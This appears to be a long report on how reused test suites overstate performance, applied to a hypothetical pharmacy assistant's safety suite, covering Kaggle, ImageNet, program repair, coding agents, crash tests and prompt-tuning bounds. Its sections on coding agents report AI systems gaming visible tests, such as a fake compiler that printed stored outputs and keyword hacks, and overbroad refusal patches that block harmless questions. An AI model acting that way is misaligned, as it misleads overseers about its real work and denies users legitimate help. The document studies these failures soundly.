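Machine learning leaderboards usually show only a little of this overfitting. On most of those that researchers have checked, reusing a test set thousands of times inflated scores by about a percentage point or less. The exceptions matter here because several resemble a safety suite more than the typical leaderboard does. Almost all of this evidence comes from people or programs that trained models and chose among them, rather than editing prompts.

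### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In the usual format, entrants download labelled training data and an unlabelled test set, then submit predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle divides the test set into a public and a private part, normally at random. Entrants see their public scores throughout the competition, but Kaggle picks the winner by private score, which stays hidden until the end. Entrants can therefore adapt to the public score but not the private one, so the difference between the two approximates the adaptivity gap.

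Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy, searching for overfitting at three levels of detail.

The researchers first plotted each submission's private score against its public score. If entrants had overfitted on a large scale, the public scores of later submissions would have kept rising while their private scores stalled. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the trend stayed close to the line where the two scores are equal.

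The researchers then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, because the leaders have probably adapted the most and a plot of every submission can hide a problem among them. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of this group overstated their private scores by about a point. In a speech recognition competition of similar popularity, the top group's public scores understated their private scores by about a point.

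In their finest-grained analysis, they calculated how often a random split alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed, and they did find signs of overfitting. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, most of all among the top 10% of submissions and least among each team's first submission. We'd expect that order if entrants were adapting to the public score. But the Allstate test set had almost 200,000 examples, and with that many, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also treats each submission as if it had its own random split, when they all shared one.

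In most of the 34 competitions, the average gap across all submissions was between −2 and 2 points. Five had larger gaps. In two of these, the organisers hadn't split the test set at random. The other three had test sets of only 300, 418 and 500 examples. Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, and they suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

A normal size for a safety suite is 200 tests, so the small competitions are especially relevant. The paper's appendix gives test set sizes for 32 of the 34 competitions. Six had a public part of 400 examples or fewer, and three of those six are outliers. Of the 26 with a larger public part, only the two with non-random splits are outliers. This could be because small test sets let entrants overfit, but small sets also make both scores noisy. If a model is right 85% of the time and each part has 200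 examples, chance alone gives the gap between its scores a standard deviation of 3.6 points. In at least two of the small competitions, the gap also shrank among the best submissions, where overfitting should have made it widest. The Kaggle data are therefore weak evidence either way about overfitting to suites of this size.

The figure in *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) sounds worse. On average, public and private scores differ by 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. The measure counts differences in both directions, so ordinary noise adds to it. It also includes competitions whose private data came from a later period than the public data.

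### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers have been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, for much longer than the few months a Kaggle competition usually lasts, so overfitting has had more time to build up. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for both collections, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and scored existing models on the new images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, according to Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026).

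The pattern of the drops doesn't match overfitting, although drops of that size look like it. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, and recent gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new images. Instead, the ranking largely held, and models that were better on the old test were better on the new one by at least as much. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which is distribution shift. Roelofs and colleagues caution that overfitting and distribution shift are hard to separate when researchers assemble a new test set from scratch.

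A stable ranking is also weaker evidence against overfitting than it first appears, because every score could be inflated by the same amount. Fregonara and colleagues produced this effect on a small scale by deliberately tuning on the test set. They took eight model designs on each of five benchmarks. For each design, they trained 30 versions with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best version twice, once by its score on the test set and once by its score on a separate validation set. They did this for 30 different splits of the data, training 36,000 models in total. They measured inflation as the test score of the version picked on the test set minus the test score of the version picked on the validation set.

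| Benchmark | Examples available for all splits | Inflation in points (average of eight designs) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 9,594 | 0.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.3 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 |

All 40 combinations of design and benchmark showed some inflation, yet the top design on every benchmark was the same under both methods. Only two pairs of neighbouring designs swapped ranks, and each pair was too close to separate. Inflation was largest on the benchmarks with the least data, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways. In this experiment, a program drew all the settings at random, without using earlier results. Fregonara and colleagues say that manual tuning, which does use them, could inflate scores more.

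### Why the effect stays small

Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack shows that reused tests can mislead people much more than they do in ordinary practice, so something about that practice must limit the effect. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but not all of them apply to safety suites.

**Similar models make similar errors.** Mania, Miller and colleagues proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that this reduces overfitting when a test set is reused. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be right on 18% of questions, and on a 200-question test the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points. If they differ on only 4% of questions, the standard deviation is 1.4 points. Luck therefore has far fewer chances to produce a false winner among a thousand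 similar models than among a thousand unrelated ones. This should help the pharmacy too, since its successive prompts are so alike. Similarity makes comparisons between prompts more reliable, but every prompt will still score too high if the 200 tests happen to be easy.

**Many classes leave less room to overfit.** A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is nearly always wrong, so an attacker has little to gain from combining random guesses. This is the intuition behind Feldman and colleagues' result. It can't be the full explanation, because 40 of the 120 Kaggle competitions used AUC, which normally measures yes-or-no predictions, and Roelofs and colleagues found much the same results there. It also gives no reassurance about safety suites, where the choice is usually between refusing and answering.

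**Entrants act only on improvements.** Someone who ignores every result except a clear new record learns very little about the test set from each submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm enforces this habit, and they suggest that researchers may follow it anyway. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how much seeing full scores matters, using AI agents based on Claude Opus that developed models for eight tasks. Agents told only whether each new model beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

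The explanation gets weaker when a leaderboard reports several scores, as Allouah and Duchi showed with their random routers. They also tried releasing feedback only when a submission improved by more than half a point. On one benchmark, the attacker's final entry then came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 66.8% of trials with task-by-task scores, compared with 8.4% with a single overall score. A safety suite that scores each kind of failure separately is closer to the task-by-task case. Finding out whether ordinary developers have this problem would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persisted on fresh data.

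Bertran and colleagues favour a different explanation, that successful strategies are short. They had an agent summarise the winning strategy for each task in at most 32 tokens, then gave the summary and the training data to a new agent that had never seen the validation set. The new agent largely matched the original's performance. A strategy that fits in 32 tokens, such as a model size, an optimiser and a batch size, can't carry much information about individual test examples.

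They then tried to make the explanation fail by giving agents access to the validation data itself and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the held-out one, and these advantages disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary. Access and instructions changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The agents were also training models, not writing system prompts, but this is still some of the closest evidence available on the difference between seeing a score and seeing the tests.

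Even a short description gives little formal protection against overfitting on a small test suite. Bertran and colleagues count possible descriptions in the same way as Dwork and colleagues. For a strategy described in at most 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the guaranteed margin is 6 points on 50,000 tests and 98 points on 200. They call the bound loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. However, a system prompt with fifteen patches is much longer than 32 tokens, which widens the margin.

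### Entrants who tuned to the board

The best-documented case of an entrant overfitting to a leaderboard comes from the Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge, which physicists ran on Kaggle in 2014. Entrants had to separate simulated particle collisions that produced a Higgs boson from collisions that didn't. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020) report in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* that Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. By its own account, the team had "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score.

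The team's performance curve is stronger evidence of overfitting than its fall of seven places, which could be bad luck because the top ten were close together. Entrants had to choose how many collisions to label as Higgs events. The team's public score peaked sharply at one setting, but its private score had no matching peak. The winner, Gabor Melis, had a much flatter curve and credited his edge to careful cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding out parts of the training data to check a model. Overfitting kept the Higgs team from winning, but it still beat almost all of the nearly 2,000 participants.

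In the M5 competition, entrants forecast Walmart's daily sales, and many top teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor between 1.02 and 1.05 because sales had been rising and the factor improved their public scores. The trend broke in June 2016, the period the private scores covered. Bönisch and Losaria report that some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while others that had avoided the multiplier rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. Both adaptation to the public scores and distribution shift contributed to the failure. A held-out set drawn at random from the public period wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the multiplier would have helped there too.

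The ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract visual puzzles, had reported roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by the end of 2024. Even if entrants had written all 10,000 programs before seeing any scores, the Hoeffding margin would be 25 points, and in practice they could learn from each result. These figures measure the opportunity to overfit, not how much anyone's score was inflated.

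### Leaderboards for language models

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists overfitting among the standard complaints about benchmarks. In an article of the same title, he accepts these complaints but argues that benchmarks worked because they ranked models reliably. Rankings often carry over to other datasets, although absolute scores don't, even when the datasets are similar. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

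Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to language models. Companies train them on different and mostly undisclosed data, so one model may rank higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. Benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes the objection about training data more strongly, claiming that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data.

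Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, write that the Kaggle and ImageNet findings "deeply surprised" them. They now consider leakage and contamination the biggest problems in evaluating generative AI. Most of them work for Kaggle, so they have an interest in arguing for more competitions, but they also describe many leaks in Kaggle's own contests. In one, the organisers had processed the files in label order, so entrants could work out the labels from the timestamps.

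Selection can inflate scores on language model leaderboards too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It reports that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators replied that other companies could also test models before release, and that the best of several versions may really be better. Both sides can be right, and new votes on the chosen version would show how much of its score was luck.

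### What carries over to safety suites

The biggest difference is that the pharmacy's developers use their tests partly as training data. Kaggle entrants fit their models to separate training data (250,000 labelled collisions in the Higgs challenge) and use the public score to choose among the results. The pharmacy's developers have only their 200 tests, so they write patches based on the failures and then score the patched prompt on the same tests.

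Fregonara and colleagues found that picking a version by its test score on RTE inflated that score by about 2 points. Training on the test examples inflated scores by about 25 points or more, since every design then reached at least 98.9% and none had averaged above 74% when tuned properly. Patching a prompt lies somewhere between these two. A developer who only uses the score to choose between two finished prompts is doing what leaderboard entrants do, and can expect modest inflation. Reading each failure and writing a line to fix it is closer to training on the test, so the Kaggle results give little reason to expect inflation to stay modest in that case.

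Kaggle entrants see the test questions but usually not the answers. In a competition on cancer mutations, one team found the test data on a public website with the answers, and the organisers moved to a second stage with new test data. Developers who edit prompts to pass safety tests normally have the equivalent of those answers from the start.

One of the five Kaggle outliers also had data that fell into groups, much like test families. It used about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, so Roelofs and colleagues treated its test set as very small.

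Kaggle entrants also have different incentives from the pharmacy's developers. They know from the start that a hidden score will decide the prizes, so they have good reason to check their models on their own data, as Melis did. Kaggle's low rates of overfitting come from people who expected to be scored this way. If the pharmacy's managers approve the launch based on the visible suite, the developers have much less reason to look for failures elsewhere.

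A leaderboard mainly ranks models, whereas a safety suite usually has a pass mark. Suppose the pharmacy requires 95%, and two prompts score 99% and 96% on its suite but 90% and 86% on fresh tests. Their ranking stays the same, as rankings largely did on ImageNet, but both prompts now fail.

Small gaps also matter more when scores are close to 100%. In the Allstate competition, accuracies were around 55%, so a one-point gap meant entrants were wrong about 46% of the time instead of 45%. If an assistant passes 99% of its safety tests but its true pass rate is 98%, it fails twice as often as its developers think.

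## What happens to code and cars designed to pass a known test?

The pharmacy's developers can read the tests they edit against, so their work is closer to ordinary programming than to a Kaggle competition. Software researchers have studied this situation directly, in experiments where a person or a program edits code until it passes a visible test suite, and an independent suite then scores the result. No model trains on the tests. Scores on the two suites often differ by tens of points, compared with the one or two points typical of leaderboards, although designing to the test doesn't explain all of the difference.

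### Repairing student programs

An automated repair tool edits a faulty program until the program passes its tests. In the 2015 paper *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues tried two such tools on faulty homework from an introductory programming course. The assignments were tiny, such as finding the median of three numbers, and each had two test suites. The instructor wrote one suite, with six to nine tests, from the written requirements. A test generator called KLEE produced most of the other, choosing inputs that would run every branch of a correct solution.

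One of the tools, GenProg, makes random changes by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, and favours variants that pass more tests. The other, TrpAutoRepair, tries single random edits. When the tools used the instructor's tests, a patch counted as successful only if it passed all of them, and the median successful patch from each tool passed 75% of KLEE's tests. Most patches that overfit fail only some of the held-out tests, so the share of patches that fail at least one can be high. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a measurement that put this share at 73% to 81% on two benchmarks, one of which was this collection of student programs.

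The two suites came from different sources, so overfitting doesn't explain the whole 25-point gap. Comparing results before and after repair is more informative. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. The pharmacy's assistant would be in that position, since it passed 85% of its tests before anyone patched it.

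For example, one student's median function passed five of KLEE's six tests and six of the instructor's seven. Using KLEE's tests, GenProg added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. The patched function passed all six of KLEE's tests but failed two of the instructor's, one more than before.

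Smith and colleagues found that turning off GenProg's step for removing unnecessary edits from a patch made no significant difference to overfitting, although how well Bertran and colleagues' short strategies held up might suggest that smaller patches would overfit less. Combining several patches by majority vote barely helped either.

The study also offers rare evidence about people. Students could submit their homework as often as they liked, and each time they learned how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but not what the tests were. Their grades depended on how many tests they passed. Their final programs also often failed KLEE's tests, and the difference between students and tools wasn't statistically significant. But the students were beginners, and they could have failed held-out tests because they didn't understand a requirement rather than because they had adapted to the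 score.

### Repair by deletion

GenProg's developers had reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch produced the right output even on the tests used to accept it. The other 18 defects each had a patch that passed, but GenProg had correctly fixed only two of them.

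The 37 false successes came from faulty checks. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was right. For the PHP language, the script that checked the results was written in PHP and ran on the patched version. If a patch broke PHP badly enough to crash the script, the test harness could count the crash as a pass.

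Of 110 GenProg patches that really passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program or making it stop early. Typically, one test triggered a bug in some feature and no other test used that feature, so removing it made the whole suite pass. Qi and colleagues then built a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, doing at least as well as GenProg on both counts.

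A safety prompt that refuses everything is the same kind of repair. Harmless requests in the suite rule out that prompt, but narrower refusals can still pass. If the pharmacy's only tests about methadone are dangerous requests, an instruction to refuse all questions about methadone passes them all, even though it also blocks a patient from asking whether to take a prescribed dose with food.

Deletion can also remove a protection. In libtiff, a badly coded check against oversized numbers rejected a valid file. One test exposed the bug, but no test required the check to reject anything. The generated patches deleted the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine. The pharmacy's developers could make the same mistake if a rule about sedatives blocks a harmless question in a test. Deleting the rule would make that test pass, and no other test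 would fail unless it depended on the rule.

GenProg didn't produce correct patches even with better tests. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. One likely reason is that the correct fixes were mostly outside the set of edits GenProg could make. Human developers can make a wider range of edits, and Qi and colleagues note that the human patches for these defects were typically correct. A test suite may therefore be good enough for a developer who understands the program and wants it to work, but too weak for a tool that only searches for edits that pass the tests.

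### Old tests and new faults

Most software teams keep their old tests and rerun them after every change to check that it hasn't broken something that used to work. This is called *regression testing*. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* describes an experiment that shows why it is needed. The researchers gave two language models the tests that a real bug fix had to pass, which developers normally don't have in advance. Of 223 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed those tests, 13 (6%) failed older tests of other behaviour. For GPT-4o it was 22 of 194 (11%).

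Seeing old tests can also help the code's author. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents handled a series of requests on the same project. Two models scored 4 to 5 points higher when they could see the regression tests left over from earlier requests. The tests helped partly by keeping the agents from breaking existing code and partly by hinting at the names and conventions that later tests would assume. The tests for each new request stayed hidden, so the gain carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen.

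But a regression suite only repeats existing tests. Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, called the resulting problem the *pesticide paradox*: every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it can't find, just as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it can't kill. Once the pharmacy's assistant passes all 200 tests, rerunning them won't find the faults that still make it fail 10% of unseen tests.

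The paradox can occur without overfitting. Even if every patch had been perfectly general, the suite would have stopped finding faults, because the developers had fixed everything it could detect. Overfitting adds to the problem by leaving faults in areas the suite appears to cover.

Teams usually respond by adding tests. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) builds this into a system where a program revises an agent's prompt against visible tests. In production, any hidden test the prompt fails moves into the visible set before the next revision. This strengthens the visible set, but the moved tests can no longer serve as independent checks.

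### Coverage

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. The evidence only partly supports this practice.

Smith and colleagues gave the repair tools a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests. More tests improved the patches' results on the held-out suite, though the relationship was noisy. But the source of the tests mattered more. Patches built against KLEE's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built against the instructor's tests did on KLEE's, even though KLEE's suite ran every branch of a correct solution. Its tests for the median function were full of repeated numbers, such as 0, 0 and 1, which ran the branches without exposing wrong rules.

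Tests can have high coverage without checking the output, as libtiff's test scripts show. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, the visible test ran an average of 95% of the changed lines in Claude's sound fixes and 90% in its overfitted ones, a difference too small to identify a bad fix by itself.

High test coverage is also becoming easier to achieve. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* that agents' test suites had far higher coverage than human ones, but that much of the advantage came from writing more tests. The quality of the agents' tests fell sharply as projects got larger.

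A system prompt has no branches to count, so the nearest equivalent for a safety suite is a list of harms and tactics with at least one test for each. Such a list has the same weakness. The pharmacy could tick off "overdose under a fictional pretext" with four tests about novels, without testing any other kind of fiction.

### Coding agents with visible and hidden tests

Coding agents are far more skilled than GenProg, but they also overfit to the tests they can see. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents had a written specification and visible tests they could run as they worked. Each visible test checked one feature, while the held-out tests combined features as a real user would. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's held-out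 scores were roughly 43 to 48 points lower than its visible ones, depending on the search method. Gaps tended to be larger for bigger programs and weaker models.

Three of the programs show how different the causes can be:

| Program | Visible score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% |

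OpenAI's Codex made the first of these by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored output. The search procedure had already produced the genuine compiler, but selected the fake one because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate tricks were rare. Failures like the database's were much more common. The database could join two tables or group results, but it couldn't group the results of a join.

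Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking" because the specification required the combinations. That seems too strong, since the held-out tests were harder by design and an agent that had never seen the visible suite might also have failed them. Even the genuine compiler scored ten points lower on them. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible suite, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25. The database agents apparently learned what to build from the combined tests, but the compiler agents still had trouble building it.

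*AgentSWE* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because its development and held-out cases came from the same pool. In one part of the study, coding agents tried to improve existing AI agents. The versions they selected gained 13.1 points on the development cases but only 1.8 on the held-out ones. By the subtraction used for the pharmacy's two prompts, 11.3 of the 13.1 points were overfitting. On one benchmark, two DeepSeek models wrote code that, like the pharmacy's "novel" filter, looked for keywords. The code used them to pick a set of instructions for one of the visible task types. This raised the models' development scores by 8.1 and 59.4 points but lowered both held-out scores by about 15, so unlike the pharmacy's filter, it made the product worse.

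Sometimes the tests are correct but leave out something that matters. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (*Building to the Test*, 2026) asked two agents to rebuild a web page's data table as a library, a set of parts that other programmers could reuse. The 222 tests operated a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the tests.

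In another twelve runs, the agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. They ran the tests in eleven of these runs and scored 221 or 222 every time. In seven of those eleven, the agent had built at least one of the table's four main functions into the demo page, while the library's version was unused or missing. One run had no library at all. After one GPT-5.5 run, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

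A held-out test suite that operated the same demo page would have missed this too. Ma and colleagues found it by reading the code and switching off parts of it. The task had asked for reusable parts, and in half of the twelve runs the instructions also described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

But four of the eleven runs, all by Claude Opus 4.7, reached 222 while using the library properly. Claude scored between 165 and 189 without the tests, so their feedback helped it build a better table. The experiment covered only one task, with three runs for each combination of agent and instructions, so the proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

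These agents never saw the tests' code, and the students never saw the tests at all, so hiding the text of a test isn't enough to prevent the problem. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* tested this directly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told only that the visible test still failed, 8 of its 14 newly passing fixes (57%) failed the hidden tests, compared with 64% when it could read the visible test. For GPT-4o, the share was 69% when it couldn't read the visible test and 59% when it could. The samples are too small to show a difference either way, but they give no sign of a large benefit from hiding the test.

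### The passenger side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US car insurers, publishes crash ratings that carmakers compete on. In 2012 it introduced a test that imitates clipping a tree or pole. The outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Manufacturers redesigned 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three quarters then earned the top rating, "good".

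IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that engineers ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side. On the passenger side, one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the Toyota RAV4, the worst of the seven, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

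Cars aren't perfectly symmetrical, and IIHS thought the small differences in two of the models could be normal variation between tests. The larger differences are harder to explain that way. IIHS also ran an older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and one other model, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car, so companies that sell worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the narrower test.

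Manufacturers could have produced this result without cheating. IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver but many have no passenger. The improvements may not have reached passengers, but the results don't show that passengers became less safe.

The difference between the two sides was also hard to see. When engineers removed the bumper covers, only two of the seven SUVs looked asymmetrical. Two others looked symmetrical but still had substantially more damage on the passenger side. A manufacturer can strengthen one side by using a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal. Reading a patched system prompt may also fail to reveal overfitting, because a general instruction and a narrow one can look equally sensible.

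IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten cars in the first official group were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. Those cars were newer than the 2016 group and of a different class. The small SUVs in AutoGuide's *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018) are a closer comparison, though they were different models from those tested in 2016. Five of the seven were rated good, one marginal and one poor. By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides, according to its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

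Designing to the original test saved lives. The 2023 analysis covered frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 and adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. Drivers of cars with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. The benefit in the kind of crash tested is probably larger, since the data included all frontal crashes. A safety suite can similarly make a product much safer in the situations it tests but hardly any safer in others.

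### Where the comparison breaks down

A code patch that names one case has no effect on similar cases, but a language model can apply an instruction more broadly than its author planned. If the pharmacy's prompt forbids lethal doses "for a novel", the model might also refuse when a user mentions a screenplay. Prompt patches could therefore carry over to new inputs better than code patches do, but they can also cause harm where a code patch would have no effect. Commey found that a few generic rules worsened a model's answers from cited documents.

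An average score on held-out tests may understate the harm from a narrow patch, because attackers search for the assistant's gaps, whereas a car hits a tree or pole on its weaker side only by chance.

The biggest difference is that code often has an exact specification. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to define a correct patch or to recognise one, but the right behaviour was clear for every defect they studied. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a working version of the table to copy. For each task, SpecBench includes a reference program that passes all the tests.

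There is no reference pharmacy assistant to define the correct replies. If a worried parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, one pharmacist might want the assistant to give a figure, and another might want it to give only the number for poison control. If both wrote tests, no prompt could pass them all. Suppose the people who write the held-out tests would fail 5% of the replies that the development test writers would pass, and the two groups otherwise agree. A prompt that follows the development standard perfectly, on every possible question, would then score 100% on the development tests and 95% on the held-out tests. The five-point gap would come entirely from the disagreement about what is safe, even though it would look like overfitting.

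## Do tuned prompts hold up on inputs they were not tuned on?

Prompts tuned on tens of thousands of examples do almost as well on new inputs of the same kind. Prompts tuned on a few dozen usually beat the original prompt on new inputs, but they can lose more than half the gain they showed during tuning. In most of the experiments behind these findings, a program wrote the prompts, and the tasks were ones like labelling images or applying a rule of evidence, rather than refusing dangerous requests.

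### The case that they do

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tuned prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To sort photographs into ten classes, a user writes a description of each class, and CLIP assigns each photograph to the description that fits it best. Their program, which they compare to "an overeager prompt engineer", changed only the descriptions and left CLIP's weights fixed. It built each description one token at a time from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, always keeping the token that gave the fewest errors on the training images.

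With tuned prompts, the larger of two CLIP models mislabelled 2.3% of CIFAR-10's training images and 2.8% of its test images. The gap was wider on the other image collections, but never more than about five percentage points. Hand-written prompts also had similar error rates on ImageNet, 24.3% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. The hand-written result is weaker evidence about tuning, because the prompts came from earlier papers and the comparison doesn't show how closely their writers had fitted them to these images.

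The researchers also scrambled the labels on some of the training images to see whether the program would overfit badly. Ordinary neural networks can memorise random labels, and then they score well on the training images and badly on everything else. The prompts couldn't memorise them, and accuracy fell on both the training and test images as more labels were scrambled. A few words per class apparently can't encode the exceptions, at least in a model like CLIP, which only compares descriptions with images and doesn't follow instructions.

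### The cost of a prompt

Akinwande and colleagues explain the small gaps with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that is stronger for systems that seemed likely choices before anyone saw the data. They use a language model to decide how likely a prompt was. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt satisfies

true failure rate ≤ failure rate on the tests + √((*C* + ln(*n*/δ) + 2) / (2*n* − 1)).

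- *C* is the prompt's cost: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to its text. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Ordinary phrases cost little and strings of rare words cost a lot.
- *n* is the number of tests. It sits in the denominator, so four times as many tests roughly halve the margin.
- δ is the chance of drawing tests so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. For 95% confidence it is 0.05.
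- ln(*n*/δ) + 2 is an overhead that grows very slowly, from 10.3 at 200 tests to 12.6 at 2,000.

This is the union bound with the 5% risk of failure divided unequally among prompts. Likely prompts get most of the risk, so they need less margin than unlikely ones.

The guarantee covers every possible prompt at once, so it holds however the developers found theirs, even if they read every failed test. This makes it more useful here than the bounds that count runs of the suite, which no longer hold once developers see the tests.

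Suppose the pharmacy's developers add one patch that costs 50 nats. They wrote the first prompt before seeing any tests, so they can take it as given and count only the cost of the patch, meaning how surprising the language model would find it as a continuation of that prompt. With 200 tests, the margin is

√((50 + 8.3 + 2) / 399) ≈ 0.389,

or about 39 points. With 2,000 tests it is √((50 + 10.6 + 2) / 3,999) ≈ 0.125, or 12.5 points. An assistant that passes every test after the patch is therefore sure of a true pass rate of only 61% in the first case and 87.5% in the second.

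Fifty nats is enough for only a few words. In a later study of prompts for spotting hate speech, the question "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" used 44.5 nats. If each of the pharmacy's fifteen patches uses 50 nats, the total is 750. The margin is then 138 points with 200 tests, which guarantees nothing, and 44 points with 2,000 tests. Returning the margin to 12.5 points would take about 24,500 tests. The real total might be lower, because a patch that resembles earlier ones is easier to predict and so uses fewer nats.

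The same arithmetic works well for ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. It gives an upper bound of 31.9% on the error of the hand-written prompts, about six points above the error measured on the test images.

The penalty depends on how surprising a rule's wording is, not directly on how widely the rule applies. A narrow rule such as "Block messages that mention a novel and a drug" may carry no larger a penalty than a broad one such as "never give lethal doses, whatever the stated purpose". A low penalty limits how misleading the overall score can be, but it doesn't show which patches are narrow.

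### What the guarantee assumes

The tests have to be independent draws from the questions customers will ask. If shared templates make the pharmacy's 200 tests equivalent to only about 50 independent ones, the margin for a single 50-nat patch is 77 points.

The developers also have to fix the language model, and any text they give it first, before they see the tests. If they write the patch and then look for a language model that assigns it a high probability, the bound's complexity term will be too low. Akinwande and colleagues add that the model being prompted must not have trained on the tests, which they couldn't check for CLIP because its training data isn't public. The bound applies to the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

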